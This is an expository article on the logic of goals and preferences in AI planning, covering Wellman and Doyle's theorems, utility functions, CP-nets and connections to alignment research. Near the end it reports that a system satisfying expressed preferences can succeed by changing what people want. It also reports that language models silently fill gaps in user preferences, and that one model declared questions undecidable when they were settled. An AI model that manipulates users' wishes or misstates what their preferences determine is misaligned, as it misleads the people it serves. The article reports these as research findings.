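Combining goals is safer than splitting them. Doyle and colleagues state two theorems about this in their logic, which builds every condition from basic sentences. Testing a condition in this logic involves holding fixed the basic sentences that do not affect it. Both theorems require that the two goals not depend on any of the same basic sentences.

- Theorem 20: if two such goals are each a conjunction of basic sentences or their negations, then "both" is also a goal.
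- Theorem 21: if two such goals have any form, then "at least one" is also a goal.

The restriction on form in Theorem 20 is necessary. Suppose a banana is worth 1, an orange 1 and a mango 10, and the values add. "Banana or mango" is a goal because any outcome with at least one of them beats the outcome with neither. "Orange" is also a goal. But "an orange, and a banana or mango" is not a goal, because a banana and an orange satisfy it and are worth 2, while a mango alone fails it and is worth 10.

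Theorem 21 also needs a restriction, which the published version lacks. With the same fruit, "banana" is a goal and so is "orange and mango", since having both of those is better than having one or neither. But "a banana, or an orange and a mango" is not a goal, because a banana alone satisfies it and is worth 1, while a mango alone fails it and is worth 10. The proof fails because a compound goal can be unmet in several ways, some much better than others. The theorem holds if each goal is a basic sentence, a negated one, or several of these joined by "or". Joining two basic goals, such as "fed" and "rested", with either "and" or "or" therefore gives another goal.

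Theorem 20 is consistent with Wellman and Doyle's warning in the AAAI paper that even if two conditions are both goals in an exact framing, their conjunction may fail to be a goal in some other framing. The logic compares only outcomes with the same lottery result, and if "fed" and "rested" are goals, being both is at least as good as any alternative with that result. Another framing can match a fed, rested monkey without a winning ticket to a hungry, tired monkey with one, just as the "match" attribute did for bananas, and the conjunction can then fail to be a goal.

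### Options for designers

Wellman and Doyle concluded that designers who want to justify a planner's behavior must either add assumptions about what its goals mean or express preferences in some other way. Doyle and colleagues added a third option, which is to defend an unsound step as a heuristic.

Splitting a goal can be sound under an added assumption. Suppose the designer assumes that the traveler's preference about the flight does not depend on the room. If "flight and room" is a goal, having both is at least as good as having the room alone. By the assumption, having the flight alone is then at least as good as having neither, so "flight" is a goal. The designer still has to check the assumption, which is false for this traveler.

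Doyle and Wellman defend the heuristic option with the example of searching for "the tallest smartest Patagonians". These people need not be among the tallest Patagonians or the smartest, but someone looking for them "could do worse" than to start with those two groups. Doyle and Wellman accept such shortcuts but ask designers to recognize that an unsound step may lead to actions that conflict with the stated preferences, or may add assumptions that change those preferences.

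Neither option ranks a fed monkey against a rested one. To rank them, the user needs a richer language that can express how goals compare.

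## Comparing goals and turning them into utility functions

Doyle and colleagues supplied such a language later in 1991. In their logic of *relative desire*, a user can compare any two conditions, as in "fed over rested", not just a condition with its opposite.

### Relative desire

The central definition, which relies on basic sentences such as "fed" and "rested", reads:

- *p over q*, written p ≥ q, holds if every outcome with p but not q is at least as good as every outcome with q but not p, whenever the two outcomes agree on all the basic sentences that p and q do not depend on.

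A goal is the special case of "p over q" in which q is ¬p. Here "p but not ¬p" means p, and "¬p but not p" means ¬p, so "p over ¬p" compares having p with lacking it, other things being equal.

A few comparisons between goals can settle most of the pairs of outcomes that the goals alone leave open. For the monkey that wants to be fed, rested and dry, the three goals left 9 of the 28 pairs open. Adding "fed over rested" and "rested over dry" settles eight of them. For example, being fed and dry is now at least as good as being only rested, because it is at least as good as being only fed, which is at least as good as being only rested. The one pair still open is being only fed versus being rested and dry.

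The user can settle that pair too, but must word the statement carefully. "Rested and dry over fed" also covers a monkey that is fed and rested but wet. Combined with the other two comparisons, that statement implies a tie among all three outcomes that achieve two goals. "Rested, dry and hungry over fed, tired and wet" compares only the intended pair.

Such comparisons are not always transitive. "Fed over rested" and "rested over dry" do give "fed over dry" here, but other inferences of the same form fail. "Rested" over "rested or fed" is always true, because no outcome has the first without the second, which leaves nothing to compare. "Rested or fed" over "fed" is true for the same reason. Transitivity would then give "rested over fed", which is false for a monkey that would rather eat.

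Doyle and colleagues prove that transitivity holds if the first and last conditions are basic sentences or their negations and the three conditions have no basic sentences in common. The published theorem omits another necessary assumption, that the middle condition can be either true or false. If the middle condition is always true, both comparisons hold trivially and imply nothing about how the first and last conditions compare.

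Relative desires rank outcomes but do not measure how much better one is than another. A planner needs numerical utilities to choose between a certain meal and a gamble that might bring both a meal and a nap, or neither.

### From stated preferences to numbers

In *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1992), Wellman and Doyle proposed building a utility function from separately specified parts. A military transport planner, for example, might have one part for the value of different types of cargo and another for the tradeoff between cost and lateness, and combine them when a decision involves both. A separate part makes sense only if its features have utility independence, meaning that preferences among gambles on them do not depend on the other features.

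Somebody still has to supply the numbers for each part. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) showed how a program can calculate them in three steps from relative desires alone.

1. **Rules become patterns.** Suppose four yes/no features describe a computer science tutor: lives in Cambridge, got an A in Software Engineering, got an A in Computer Systems, has graduated. The user prefers "an A in Software Engineering and not yet graduated" over "an A in Computer Systems". Write 1 for yes, 0 for no, and a star for a feature that can take either value but must be the same on both sides. The rule becomes three patterns: `*100 ≻ *111`, `*100 ≻ *011` and `*100 ≻ *010`. The left side meets only the first condition, and the right sides are the three ways of meeting only the second.
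2. **Patterns become arrows.** Each outcome is a point in a graph, and each pattern adds arrows from better outcomes to worse ones. The pattern `*100 ≻ *111` adds two, one for tutors who live in Cambridge and one for tutors who do not. If the arrows form a loop, the rules contradict each other.
3. **Paths become utilities.** If there are no loops, the program can score each outcome by the paths that lead out of it or into it, so that every arrow runs from a higher score to a lower one.

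McGeachie and Doyle give several scoring functions and compare them on an example with seven outcomes. The user prefers m1 to m2, m3 to m4, and m4 to both m5 and m6, and m7 appears in no preference. For a given outcome, the *minimizing* function counts the arrows on the longest path out of it, and the *descendant* function counts all the outcomes reachable from it. The *maximizing* function takes the length of the longest path in the whole graph and subtracts the length of the longest path into the outcome.

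| Function | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 | m5 | m6 | m7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Descendant | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximizing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three functions respect the four stated preferences, so the user's statements do not determine which function is right. The functions treat m7 differently. The minimizing function gives it 0, the joint lowest value, while the maximizing function gives it 2, the joint highest. A planner using the maximizing function would accept m7 as readily as m1 or m3, which is dangerous if m7 is a disaster the user never thought to rule out. A planner using the minimizing function would pass up m7 even if it were a pleasant surprise.

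The functions can also differ when the user did rank the outcomes. For example, the minimizing function gives an expected utility of 1 to both m4 for certain and an even chance of m3 or m5, but the descendant function gives 2 to the certain option and 1.5 to the gamble. The user said only that m3 is better than m4 and m4 better than m5, which doesn't settle whether they would prefer the gamble.

The method also ignores any feature that no rule mentions. If the monkey's rules never mention the box, an outcome with a broken box gets the same utility as an otherwise identical outcome with an intact one. Goal preference does not rank those two outcomes, but the utility function makes the monkey indifferent between them.

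In the worst case, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. McGeachie and Doyle give four rules that rank all 16 combinations of four features in a single chain, in the order of the binary numbers from 0 to 15. Thirty rules of this kind would produce a chain of more than a billion outcomes. But this ranking has a much simpler utility function, the value of each outcome read as a binary number, so the example does not prove that every method must be slow. McGeachie and Doyle left the true complexity of the problem open.

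*Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002) reduces the computation by dividing the features into groups, building a small graph for each group and adding the results with suitable weights. The method first treats every feature as independent of the others. It then merges features into one group when two rules show that the preference for one reverses with the value of another, as the preference for a coat does with rain. With 1,024 features in groups of ten, each graph has only 1,024 points. The method takes polynomial time if the groups stay this small and few rules conflict, but the worst case is still exponential. It also makes another assumption about what the user left unsaid, which is that features are independent unless the rules show otherwise, so features that interact can end up in separate groups.

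### Preferences with exceptions

A goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense allows no exceptions. Boutilier (1994) thought this condition was very strong and probably rarely met. His *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* replaced "all else being equal" with "all else being normal".

In Boutilier's logic, "ideally B given A" means that B is true in all the best outcomes in which A is true. Someone can then, without contradiction, prefer coffee, prefer tea if the coffee will be delayed, and prefer coffee despite the delay if it is late at night. Each more specific preference overrides the more general one.

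The drawback of this flexibility is that a joint goal can always be split into parts, even when achieving only one part might leave the agent worse off. The best outcome for the traveler includes both a flight and a hotel room, so each is a goal in Boutilier's logic, although a flight without a room is worse than staying home. The logic does handle new constraints well. If the traveler learns that every hotel is full, the best remaining outcome has no flight, so a flight is no longer a goal.

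Boutilier adds a second ranking, which orders outcomes by how normal they are, and distinguishes facts the agent can change from facts it cannot. His agent plans for the most normal situations that fit what it knows. Because the two rankings have no common scale, the agent cannot weigh a small gain against an unlikely disaster. Boutilier recognizes this limitation and gives the example of a robot that could save three minutes fetching coffee by running across the street instead of using the crosswalk.

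Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, also let specific desires override general ones, but they attached degrees to desires. A user can desire one thing "by e degrees" if another is true, and the system can account for surprising outcomes that are extremely good or bad. The drawback is that the user has to supply the degrees.

Boutilier objected that an earlier version of Tan and Pearl's system kept the comparison with other things equal, which he thought unsuitable for conditional preferences, and did not consider what the agent can control. The system also moved outcomes toward a neutral value when preferences were incomplete, which he did not think was obviously useful. Under this approach, an unmentioned outcome like m7 would tend toward the middle instead of the top or bottom.

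### CP-nets

A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, keeps the "other things being equal" condition but lets the preferred value of one variable depend on the values of others. Each variable has a table that ranks its values, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's ranking depends on the first variable's value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applications include recommendation systems and product configuration.

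The raincoat example needs two variables, with an arrow from rain to coat:

| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Always | Out of the rain over in the rain |
| Coat | In the rain | Coat over no coat |
| Coat | Out of the rain | No coat over coat |

Each line compares outcomes that differ in only one variable. Together they give the person's full preference order over the four outcomes, from best to worst: out of the rain without a coat, out of the rain with a coat, in the rain with a coat, and in the rain without a coat. We can get this order without deciding whether wearing a coat is a goal in general.

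CP-nets do not always give a complete ranking. If "fed" and "rested" are independent variables, a CP-net's tables do not rank a monkey that is only fed against one that is only rested, because those outcomes differ in two variables. McGeachie and Doyle's rules can make that comparison directly.

If no variable depends on itself through a loop of arrows, finding the best outcome is easy. The program sets each variable to its preferred value, starting with those that depend on nothing. Checking whether one given outcome is better than another can be much harder, because the program has to find a chain of single-variable changes that connects them. For variables with two values, the difficulty depends on the shape of the network:

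- **Each variable depends on at most one other.** Boutilier and colleagues gave an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of variables. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) improved this to linear time.
- **The arrows form no loop even if their directions are ignored.** The comparison takes polynomial time.
- **At most one directed path connects any two variables.** The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) showed that it remains hard even if no variable depends directly on more than three others.
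- **Loops are allowed.** Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

Goldsmith and colleagues proved their result by translating STRIPS planning problems into questions about preferences. Comparing two outcomes can therefore be as hard as finding a plan. As of 2018, the exact difficulty was unknown for loop-free networks with very many paths between variables, and for variables with more than two values.

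A program can often use any order for two outcomes that does not contradict the tables. In a loop-free network, it can find such an order in time proportional to the number of variables, but the user may never have expressed that order.

### Stating objectives for AI systems

These methods generally take the user's statements as given. In 1999, Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason described a case where that would be a mistake. A man called Aethelred tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. The planner describes some ways to do it, but Aethelred dislikes them all. When the planner asks why he chose 60, he has no good reason, but he has much stronger reasons to keep his salary and benefits. The planner also tells him that many early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. Aethelred puts off the decision for at least five years and resolves to enjoy his work more in the meantime.

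One explanation is that Aethelred's goal was genuine but a poor guide to action. He may still prefer retiring at 60 if his income stays the same, but retiring would reduce it. Doyle and Thomason instead describe his preferences, or the importance he gives them, as changing during the conversation. Wellman and Doyle's definition does not cover such changes, because it tests goals against a fixed preference order.

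Doyle and Thomason suggested keeping a user's general preferences in qualitative form and recalculating the utility function whenever the user revises them. They noted that researchers had hardly explored how to do this calculation. McGeachie and Doyle took up the problem three years later.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, now face similar problems. Both lines of work draw on decision theory, so the similarity does not show that the 1991 paper influenced alignment research. The paper's documented influence is on qualitative decision theory, the study of decisions based on partial, non-numerical information. Boutilier discusses the paper directly, as do McGeachie and Doyle.

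*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences, often called "reward" or "utility", dominate alignment theory and practice, and that the field should stop treating them as basic. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system whose only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express can succeed by changing what they want. This problem also applies to Aethelred, whose financial planner changed what he wanted by giving him information and asking for his reasons. A test that checks only whether he got what he finally asked for would not distinguish this from manipulation.

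The closest recent parallel to Wellman and Doyle's approach comes from reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents with numerical rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as notation whose meaning is a preference relation, so two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. They discuss rankings of *policies*, or complete ways of behaving, rather than outcomes.

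Abel and Ho also review a 2021 theorem by Abel and other colleagues, which shows that rewards that depend only on the agent's latest step cannot express some divisions of policies into good and bad. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should turn the same way in both. Left-left and right-right must each earn more than left-right and right-left. But each pair of policies includes one left turn and one right turn in each room, so the two pairs have the same total reward, and the good policies cannot both earn more than the bad ones. Fixed bonuses for fuel and cargo failed for a similar reason.

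*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares two ways of telling an AI agent what a person wants. In an experiment on choices involving risk, one agent received 13 of a person's earlier choices and another received the person's written instructions. About half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better with instructions, and a quarter did equally well with both.

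*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses choices to study the preferences of AI models. The researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, allow only "A" or "B" as an answer, and build a graph from the results. The graph resembles McGeachie and Doyle's, but the model cannot answer that it has no preference between two outcomes.

Language models also tend to fill gaps in other people's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that the stated preferences did not settle. For example, if someone ranks items a, b, c and d from best to worst, the ranking does not determine whether they would rather have a and d together or b and c together. On almost every question of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the best single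 item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped, but not reliably. On questions about whether one item ranked above another, Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at recognizing when the preferences left the answer open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began choosing that option even when the stated preferences settled the question.
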